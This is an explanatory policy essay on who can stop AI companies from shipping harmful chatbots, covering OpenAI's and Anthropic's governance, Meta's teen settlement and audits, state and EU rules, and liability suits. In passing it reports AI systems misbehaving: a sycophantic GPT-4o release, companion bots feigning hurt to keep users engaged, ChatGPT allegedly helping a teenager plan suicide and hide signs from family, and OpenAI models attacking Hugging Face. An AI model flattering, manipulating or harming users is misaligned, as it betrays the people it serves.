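Instagram's well-being team could recommend a break reminder for teenagers, but it couldn't overrule the managers who were protecting usage figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up bodies that can overrule managers, but designed them mainly to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. It is much less clear whether these bodies would stop a chatbot from making its users lonelier or more dependent.

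### OpenAI's foundation and the California memorandum

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, but has full control over who sits on its board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change because of the charity's involvement, and agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

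- The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
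- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its board receives.
- Within a year, at least one more foundation director must serve only on the foundation's board.
- OpenAI will continue to reduce risks to "teens and others".

Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and senior managers must be available to meet with his office every quarter. Delaware obtained similar terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

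The memorandum is much closer to a binding promise than OpenAI's May 2025 pledge to block launches, because an outsider can take the company to court. But it mainly protects the committee's power to halt releases, and the committee never has to use that power, whatever it finds. A court could presumably order OpenAI to restore the power if the company took it away, but the attorney general would have little to enforce if the committee reviewed a flattering model and let it through.

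The committee has become more independent. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Altman was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Zico Kolter, who is not a director of the company, now chairs it. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, quoted this testimony as encouraging.

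Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that a safety veto inside an AI company can work. That evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed and why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

The committee also depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told them about the earlier warning signs before OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization", even though the foundation has a veto over safety decisions.

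OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained what counts as "safety and security". Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, mainly covers dangerous capabilities in areas like biology, chemistry and hacking. Under that policy, an internal group recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates makes the decision.

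There is a fairly good case that severe harm to users falls within the committee's remit. The memorandum refers to risks to teenagers, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that sycophancy could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. The committee could almost certainly stop a model from encouraging suicidal users. Its authority would be less clear if an update merely led people to spend a little less time with their friends. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the contract.

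### Two boards with almost the same members

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He also advises the US government on AI, and recuses himself from OpenAI matters in that job.

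The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics a year after the memorandum, calls Christiano's appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests it was a public relations move. The report is advocacy, and it says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. Its facts about the boards are easy to check, and the appointment did come only about six weeks before the deadline. But finding a qualified director can take months, and a company looking only for good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to object.

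The overlap matters most for decisions outside the committee's remit. Six votes make a majority of the foundation's board, so Kolter and Christiano would need support from four of the nine directors who also oversee the business to get the board to reject a growth target. The memorandum requires those nine to take annual training on their separate duties. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But directors who sit on both boards know much more about the company than outsiders would, and a fully separate board might have trouble learning what to object to.

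Legal power over a company can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board used its authority to fire Altman in November 2023, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a board acts on a finding of harm. It does suggest that directors can't easily carry out a threat to fire a popular chief executive. Delaying one model for a month requires much less of everyone, so the committee's narrower power may be more useful.

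The memorandum does not stop the foundation's board from replacing members of the committee. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but appointing more compliant members would not change that authority. Even so, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

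### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees who own no shares in the company. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which decides the other three seats. Public shareholders have the remaining 49.9%.

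Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described two limits on the founders' power. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the public's votes. The share also disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want faster growth, which should make it easier for the company to hold back a profitable but harmful product. It protects the company equally well from investors who want more caution. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year, as the AI governance specialist Rohan Sharma (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Very few investors could afford that at Anthropic's valuation.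 The trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic itself can also enforce the terms.

The trust can't normally stop a release. According to Anthropic's filing, it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the trustees became convinced that Claude was making people dependent, they could advise the company. To force a change, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. That process might correct a pattern of bad decisions over a year, but it would be far too slow for a model due out next week.

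The trust has a direct say in one situation. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a designated officer usually decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Apart from that, the trust is entitled to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but a study of lonely users would probably not be one of them.

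Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company expected trustees to concentrate on extreme events and stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. The trust's legal purpose is broader. It must make sure that Anthropic weighs the interests of people its conduct affects, including Claude's users. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, so it looks even less like a body for users' well-being.

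Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so managers can't simply dismiss one who objects. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

In October 2026, before the listing, one of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's board was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Anthropic's chief executive had the casting vote in a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. While the seat was empty, the trust could not be sure of winning a vote against him.

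Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of models. In October, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Frazier had not seen any explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

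### Experts who can advise but not decide

OpenAI's Council on Well-Being and AI has the remit that these boards and committees lack, but it doesn't have their power. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was working with the council and a network of physicians on a "trusted contact" feature, which would let adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify when they might need support, but it described no role for the council in deciding what to release. When the council unanimously opposed OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations, the company delayed the plan and shelved it only after investors and staff had also objected.

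Advice can still have an effect, because employees, journalists and investors can cite a unanimous warning from psychologists. OpenAI could easily strengthen the council by letting it publish its advice and requiring managers to reply. But the company might then show the council less, since product teams don't want outsiders to publish criticism of unfinished ideas.

Giving the council a veto would be harder to justify. Clinicians see people for whom something has gone wrong, and may underrate how much a chatbot helps everyone else. They also disagree fairly often about what a good answer is, as they did in OpenAI's tests. Requiring a large majority of the council for a veto would partly address these problems, and would still have let the council block the plan for erotica.

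### Vetoes and written reasons

Rohan Sharma proposes that companies specify in advance who can pause a launch, what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes and who can override the pause. He was writing about AI safety in general, but applied to ChatGPT, his proposal would give someone outside the product team the power to stop an update because of its effects on users. Kolter's committee, which has already delayed models, is a precedent.

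The most serious objection to a safety veto over flattering chatbots is that it is paternalistic. A veto is easy to justify when an AI system could help someone make a weapon, because the victims never agreed to the risk. When someone enjoys a flattering chatbot, the harm falls mostly on them, and they may reasonably resent a committee that takes it away. Many users were upset when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. But OpenAI usually changes the model for everyone at once, and people who opened ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, got a more flattering model without asking for it. A veto that covered only the default version would protect people who had made no choice, while leaving adults free to choose a warmer version.

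A veto would also delay model updates. OpenAI releases them often, and a committee of part-time directors can't examine every one. The committee could delegate routine approvals and review only the updates that failed a test or drew a written objection from a tester. Keeping the veto holder independent is harder. If the chief executive appoints that person and sets their pay, they will probably learn to use the veto rarely.

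Sharma would also require anyone who overrides a pause to put their name and reasons on record before the release. Drug regulation has a precedent for this. In 2024, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration overruled his own reviewers to widen the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, and the agency published his memo. The memo showed who had made the decision and let outsiders judge his argument, though it didn't change the outcome.

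The main difficulty is that a company's records would normally stay private until a lawsuit exposed them. Managers would ask lawyers to write their reasons because a plaintiff might one day read them, and the result could be as uninformative as the slides that Meta's staff edited. Testers might also come under pressure not to object in writing. Written reasons would probably do more good if someone independent, such as the safety committee, received a copy at the time.

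### Money, reporting lines and pay

Even a strong veto is of little use if the company can't afford a delay. Sharma suggests that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the scale. According to Zinner, it has about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year from September 30, 2026, or about $17 billion every 90 days if they are spread evenly. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. Anthropic could therefore easily survive holding back one model for three months, especially since its existing products would keep earning money. If it refused to wait, the reason would more likely be fear of losing ground to rivals than lack of money.

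Research on harm needs its own money too. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose the funding, staff and access to technology it gives the safety committee. The memorandum describes an agreement under which the company must supply, free of charge, the staff, research and models that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. On a fair reading, the foundation could already demand a team of researchers to study emotional reliance and have them report to Kolter, though OpenAI hasn't announced one.

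Regulators imposed a similar reporting line on large US banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A bank's chief risk officer reports to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive, so bad news can reach the board without going through the chief executive. This arrangement also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that isn't.

However, separating harm researchers from product teams can isolate them. Researchers who work beside engineers hear about a change while it is still easy to alter, but a separate team may not hear about it until a week before launch and may then seem like an obstacle. Engineers may also stop worrying about harm because it has become another department's job. A company could reduce both problems by keeping harm researchers in the product teams but giving someone outside those teams control over the researchers'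 budgets, promotions and access to data.

Fewer people advocate tying executives' pay to outcomes for users. Sharma only asks boards to consider how a delay would affect executives' pay. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its trust could ensure that leaders have incentives to check models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to market, but it did not mention users' well-being. Microsoft set a partial precedent in 2024 when, after serious breaches, it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals.

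The effect of the bonus would depend heavily on its design. Suppose an executive earns $1 million for meeting a growth target and $300,000 for keeping the rate of flattering replies below a limit. If only an update that breaks the limit would meet the target, the executive would earn $700,000 more by releasing it.

| Bonus rule | Release the update | Hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Each bonus stands alone | $1 million | $300,000 |
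| Growth bonus requires staying below the limit | $0 | $300,000 |

The first rule pays the executive to release a harmful update. The second rewards restraint but gives the executive a strong reason to keep anyone from finding too much flattery, so someone else would have to run the test. The second rule would also cover only what the test measured, so an executive could cut flattery and make up the lost growth with replies that tempt people to keep talking.

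Bonuses also matter little to people who own large stakes. Each of Anthropic's founders holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave about $4 billion. A bonus tied to users' welfare could influence the managers who run product teams, since they own far less.

### Whether any of this would have changed the April 2025 decision

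When OpenAI released HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, it already had a safety committee that, according to the memorandum, could halt releases. The company's account of the decision doesn't mention the committee. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it tested for severe risks only in models that might be more capable than any before. The committee may never have heard about HH. A trust like Anthropic's would have been even further removed from the decision, and OpenAI had not yet formed its council on well-being.

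Giving a veto to Model Behavior, the team that thought HH was off, is the proposal most likely to have stopped the release, assuming the team would have used it. If the testers' unease was as vague as OpenAI later suggested, they might not have blocked an update that colleagues had worked on for months and that users seemed to like.

Requiring written reasons would probably not have been enough. OpenAI wrote that it had considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" and decided to launch because users had responded well. A manager could honestly have written the same thing in a memo. The requirement might have helped if it had made someone record the discussion in the testers' Slack channel, where the objection seems to have been more specific.

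Protected funding for harm research could have made more difference. OpenAI's researchers on emotional reliance might have finished a sycophancy test by April if they had had their own budget and a route to the board. The testers could then have cited a score. A bonus for low sycophancy would not have helped without that test, because the company would have had no score to base it on.

Most of these proposals also wouldn't have covered OpenAI's next decision. When it withdrew HH, it went back to GG, an earlier version that was also too sycophantic. A power to block launches doesn't apply to a model that people are already using. The memorandum lets the committee require "mitigation measures", which could include withdrawing a model, but someone would first have had to tell the committee that GG was a problem.

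## Audits, data access and disclosure imposed from outside

People outside OpenAI know even less about ChatGPT's effects on users than the company's safety committee does. They can try the chatbot, read what OpenAI publishes or interview employees, but none of this shows how many users a new version has harmed. A company that doesn't want to share that evidence will usually do so only if a law or a court requires it.

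Lawsuits have produced the most evidence so far. The privacy group EPIC noted that the states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages. They got these through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. But discovery is slow and mostly covers past conduct. The states sued in 2023 and reached trial in August 2026, so much of their evidence concerned decisions Meta had made years earlier. The settlement that ended the trial gives the states a way to continue examining the company.

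### What Meta agreed to

Meta settled on August 26, 2026, without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge signed the consent judgment the same day, according to PPC Land (2026). A consent judgment is a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order. This one requires Facebook and Instagram to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and to shut them out between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

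Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, a change it had tried in a 2020 experiment called Project Daisy. According to Platformer, the experiment followed research that linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. The states presented evidence that Meta expected hiding the counts to cut its advertising revenue by 1%, and that it then declined to hide them by default. Meta has long said the results were inconclusive. Its advertising revenue in 2020 was about $84 billion, so anyone at the company who wanted the change was asking it to give up more than $800 million a year on uncertain evidence.

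News reports valued the settlement at either $17 billion or $18 billion. The main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, a wider group than the 29 states in the federal case. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Meta will owe about $5 billion of the $17.1 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent limits and comparable payments, so about $12 billion is guaranteed, plus the Texas money.

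Meta will pay over ten years. Even if it pays the full $17.1 billion, the average annual payment will be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, which PBS put at $201 billion. The limits on teenagers' time may matter more to the company than the money.

If rivals accept equivalent terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers will drop to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) argued that the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. This argument is self-interested but partly right, since a teenager whom Instagram shuts out at midnight can open TikTok. They can also open a chatbot, but the settlement doesn't make Meta's stricter limits depend on what chatbot companies do.

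### How the audit works

Swift (2026) reported that Meta whistleblowers and others considered the independent auditor a key part of the deal, and one that New Mexico had failed to get in its own court order against Meta earlier that month. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, and JURIST describe the main terms:

- Meta pays for the auditor, but must agree on the choice with a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices from both parties.
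- The auditor can question staff and examine systems, raw data and internal documents, unless legal privilege protects them.
- It reports to the committee and can raise concerns with it directly.
- If it finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding.
- The states must keep the full reports confidential, and the public gets summaries.
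- The courts can enforce or change the terms, but private individuals can't sue over a violation.

This promise is binding in the same sense as the bank loan. Most of the obligations last ten years. The auditor will assess compliance for only the first five, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, so the states will need another way to check after that.

### What the auditor could miss

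The exception for privileged material matters at Meta because its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about teenagers. Privilege protects confidential communication with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so an auditor with raw data could repeat an analysis that Meta had dropped and get the same result. The auditor probably couldn't read the advice to drop the analysis, and so might learn that a feature harms teenagers but not who chose to ignore the harm.

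Research that a company runs through its lawyers is a more serious gap. The law may protect a study from disclosure if lawyers commissioned it to prepare for a lawsuit, and an auditor who doesn't know about the study can't ask for the data behind it. The states could reduce this problem by asking Meta for a list of every study it has begun on teenagers, including those it stopped and those it considers privileged. Parties to a lawsuit already do something similar when they describe each document they withhold.

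The auditor's task is also limited to checking whether Meta carries out the agreed terms. Meta could do that without helping many teenagers. Suppose that out of 100 teenagers on Instagram, Meta's age checks identify 85, and parents lift the time limit for 34 of those. Only 51 would have a limit, even if Meta had met every requirement. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that the company needs "effectiveness obligations" and that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience. The auditor's access to raw data would help measure that harm. But if the auditor found that teenagers were no better off, Meta would probably not have to do more than it had agreed to.

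In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook, now Meta, to have an outside auditor assess its privacy controls every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users, but the required assessment gave the public no warning.

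Better incentives can make auditors more honest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

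The Meta settlement falls between the two systems. The states help choose the auditor, but Meta can reject a candidate and pays the one it accepts. If Meta paid a fixed fee through the states, and a second firm rechecked a sample of the work, the arrangement would be much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat. However, pollution is easier to recheck than compulsive use, because two people using the same instrument should get the same reading.

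### What US states require of chatbot companies

No AI company's chatbot is subject to an order like Meta's. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Character.AI's parent and xAI, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked for safety tests before release and for independent audits. They also wanted outside researchers to be able to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval, and they asked the companies to separate decisions about model safety from efforts to increase revenue.

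That last request addresses the central conflict, but compliance would be hard to check from outside. OpenAI could move its safety staff to another department and still choose the version of ChatGPT that brings the most users back. The letter also had no legal force. It mattered because the same officials might sue under existing consumer law, as they had sued Meta.

The FTC can demand information without suing anyone. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they look for harm to children. It usually publishes only a combined report, which can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

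California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots. Companies must publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users and, at least every three hours, remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

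The referral count will be hard to interpret. Suppose two chatbots each have 100,000 users in crisis. One detects 90% of these users and makes 90,000 referrals, while the other detects 30% and makes 30,000. A reader who took referrals as a measure of harm would think the chatbot that was worse at detecting crises was three times as safe. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies report how often their chatbots brought up suicide themselves, and readers could have learned much more about the product from that figure. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, along with a ban on unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot.

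Washington State's 2026 law on companion chatbots deals more directly with engagement. It forbids manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, such as a chatbot acting hurt when a young user wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found similar replies on five companion apps. An investigator can check compliance by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times, without having to estimate how lonely users become. But the law protects only minors, and the experiments on manipulative farewells involved adults.

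### Whether EU data rules cover ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern risks to society, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The companies must also pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue.

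ChatGPT has enough users to be designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began to consider whether to designate it. But lawmakers wrote the act for services that search the web or spread posts to the public, not for private conversations with a chatbot. If the Commission designated only the search feature, researchers could probably study how ChatGPT answers questions about the news but might get no data on emotional reliance. The act would need to cover the whole chatbot for researchers to run the kind of study that OpenAI and MIT did together.

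The size threshold also leaves out most companion apps, which have the sharpest conflict between engagement and welfare. Character.AI, for example, had about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025. A threshold makes sense for an expensive audit, which could ruin a small company, but regulators could test small apps from ordinary accounts at little cost to the company, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT for Teens.

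### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

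The accord has an auditor in common with the Meta settlement, but little else:

| | Meta settlement | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Meta and the states together | The company |
| What the auditor checks | Limits and protections for teenagers | Controls on what models can do and how they behave |
| Who gets the findings | Attorneys general, with summaries for the public | A committee of the company's board |
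| Who can enforce the terms | A court | Nobody |

President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. In December, the companies agreed to deadlines. Each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for the controls and will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because the companies will write the standards themselves, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a very low standard.

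The accord doesn't clearly cover harm to users. The risks Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The controls must also cover "alignment", or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to train sycophancy out of their models, so a company could count it as a failure of alignment and ask the auditor to test for it. But the auditor assesses the controls a company already has, so if OpenAI had no limit on emotional reliance, the auditor would have nothing to check.

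Adding such a limit would be fairly easy once an auditor is in place, and the accord leaves open turning its terms into law. For now, the US government is publishing less about AI models. Tech Policy Press noted that the administration had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, to stop publishing reports of its assessments.

### Protection for employees who speak up

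Employees can reveal problems that no auditor thought to ask about. Most of what the public knows about the testers' objections to HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, comes from OpenAI staff who took some risk in speaking to reporters. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

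Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, has protected employees whose work involves the most serious safety risks and who report a danger of catastrophe, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An employee who studies users' emotional reliance on chatbots would rarely qualify. California also protects employees who report suspected illegal activity, but it is usually legal to offer a chatbot that makes its users slightly lonelier.

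Turning companies' promises into legal duties strengthens employees' complaints, which is an underrated reason to do it. Once Washington banned manipulative engagement techniques for minors, for example, an employee who reported one was reporting a violation instead of disagreeing with a product decision. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2025, would go further and protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it involved no violation.

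Leaks can also lead companies to do less research. Platformer noted that Meta sharply cut internal research and data sharing after Frances Haugen, a former employee, released thousands of its documents in 2021. If employees could report confidentially to a regulator instead, companies might cut less, because they would have less reason to fear bad publicity. This would work only if the regulator had the staff to follow up.

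### Reporting incidents and registering experiments

The attorneys general asked AI companies to treat psychological harm much as they treat a data breach, by publishing response times and directly notifying the people affected. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, requires a company to report to the EU's AI Office if it learns that its model was involved in serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

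Incident reports work well for cases such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide attempt, where there is a conversation to examine. They are almost useless for small effects on many people. Zhao and colleagues, for example, could not have traced the loneliness they measured to any one conversation.

Reporting requirements can also penalize the companies that look hardest for problems, because they find more to report. US aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't fine them for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to penalize a company for a harm that it promptly reported and fixed. The promise should not cover a company that reports the same problem every year without fixing it.

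In 2019, US senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer proposed the DETOUR Act, which would have required the largest platforms to get users' informed consent for behavioral experiments and to tell the public regularly about tests meant to increase engagement. Congress didn't pass it. Asking for consent to every A/B test would be impractical, since large companies run thousands, many of them tests of details like button color.

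A register of large experiments would be less of a burden. Before a test began, the company would record what it was changing, how many people it would include, what it would measure and when it would stop. The record could stay confidential for a year to protect unreleased products. With a register, outsiders would have known that Meta had started Project Mercury and that TikTok was withholding its safer feed from some users.

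Medical trials show how much registration might change published results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of those published before 2000, when researchers began having to register their planned outcomes, 57% found that the treatment worked, compared with 8% of those published later. Better ordinary care may explain some of the drop, but researchers had also lost the freedom to choose their outcome after seeing the data.

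Whether a company has to register an experiment should depend on how many people are in it and how long it lasts. Under this rule, OpenAI would have to register a month-long test of a warmer ChatGPT on a million people, and readers of the register would notice if return visits were the only outcome listed. If companies had to register only tests that measured well-being, they could avoid registering a test by not measuring well-being.

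### Research funds and private conversations

Meta has also promised to set up an independent foundation for research on teenagers and social media, and to share data with it from users who consent. This could reverse some of the damage from its cuts after 2021. But the teenagers who consent may differ greatly from those who refuse. Suppose 10% of teenagers use Instagram compulsively, and 2% of these compulsive users consent, compared with 10% of other teenagers. Out of 1,000 teenagers, the foundation would get data on two compulsive users and 90 others, and would estimate the rate of compulsive use at about 2%. Meta could help by also giving the foundation totals for all teenagers, which would show how far the volunteers differ from the rest without identifying anyone.

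Researchers who receive Anthropic's $5 million in wellbeing grants depend on a company that is free to end the program. The money would pay for many new tests of how models behave, but probably not for a very large experiment on loneliness.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, shows how a fund can be more independent. The US government and the motor industry have each paid about half of its core budget since 1980, and neither controls its findings. In 2000, after industry groups had challenged a major study linking fine soot to early deaths, the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed the study. Britain went further in 2025 by replacing gambling companies' voluntary donations with a compulsory levy, a fifth of which funds research that a public body oversees. AI companies could pay a similar levy in proportion to revenue, so that none could withdraw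 its money after an unwelcome result.

Privacy is the best argument against giving outsiders more data. People tell chatbots things they would never post on a social network, and removing their names may not hide who they are. Even so, in January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news publishers in a copyright lawsuit. The publishers wanted to check whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. Researchers studying whether ChatGPT harms people's mental health have no comparable right to data.

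Researchers could learn a good deal without reading anyone's messages. An outside team could write software to flag conversations with signs of distress or flattery, and have OpenAI run it on both groups in an A/B test. OpenAI would return only the number of flagged conversations in each group, and an auditor would confirm that OpenAI had run the software unchanged. The team would still need to check the software for mistakes, which it could do on a small sample of conversations that users had agreed to share.

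## Lawsuits, liability and a duty of loyalty

A company that ignores a finding of harm keeps the growth it was protecting, while its users bear the harm. A lawsuit can make the company pay for some of that harm. If a company would owe $300 million for ignoring a finding, and there is a one in three chance that someone will prove in court that it did, ignoring the finding costs $100 million on average. Managers can compare that with the growth they would lose by acting on the finding.

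A plaintiff can claim that the company deceived people about the product's safety, or that it was negligent or sold a defective design. A third possibility is a duty of loyalty, which would forbid the company from putting its interest in engagement above its users' interests. Courts have long held trustees and lawyers to such a duty, but for AI companies it is mainly a scholarly proposal. The details vary by state, but roughly:

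| Claim | What the company must have known | What the plaintiff must prove about cause | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | For penalties, that it was misleading people, or should have known | That the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer | Penalties and corrected claims |
| Negligence | A risk that a careful company would have foreseen | That carelessness caused an injury | Damages |
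| Defective design | Often nothing | That the defect caused an injury | Damages |
| Disloyalty | Nothing about harm | Nothing about injury | Surrender of profits |

### What the Raine family and the states allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent, and that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family see the signs. In October 2025, they added an allegation that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules for conversations about suicide to keep people talking. By their account, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, the month he died.

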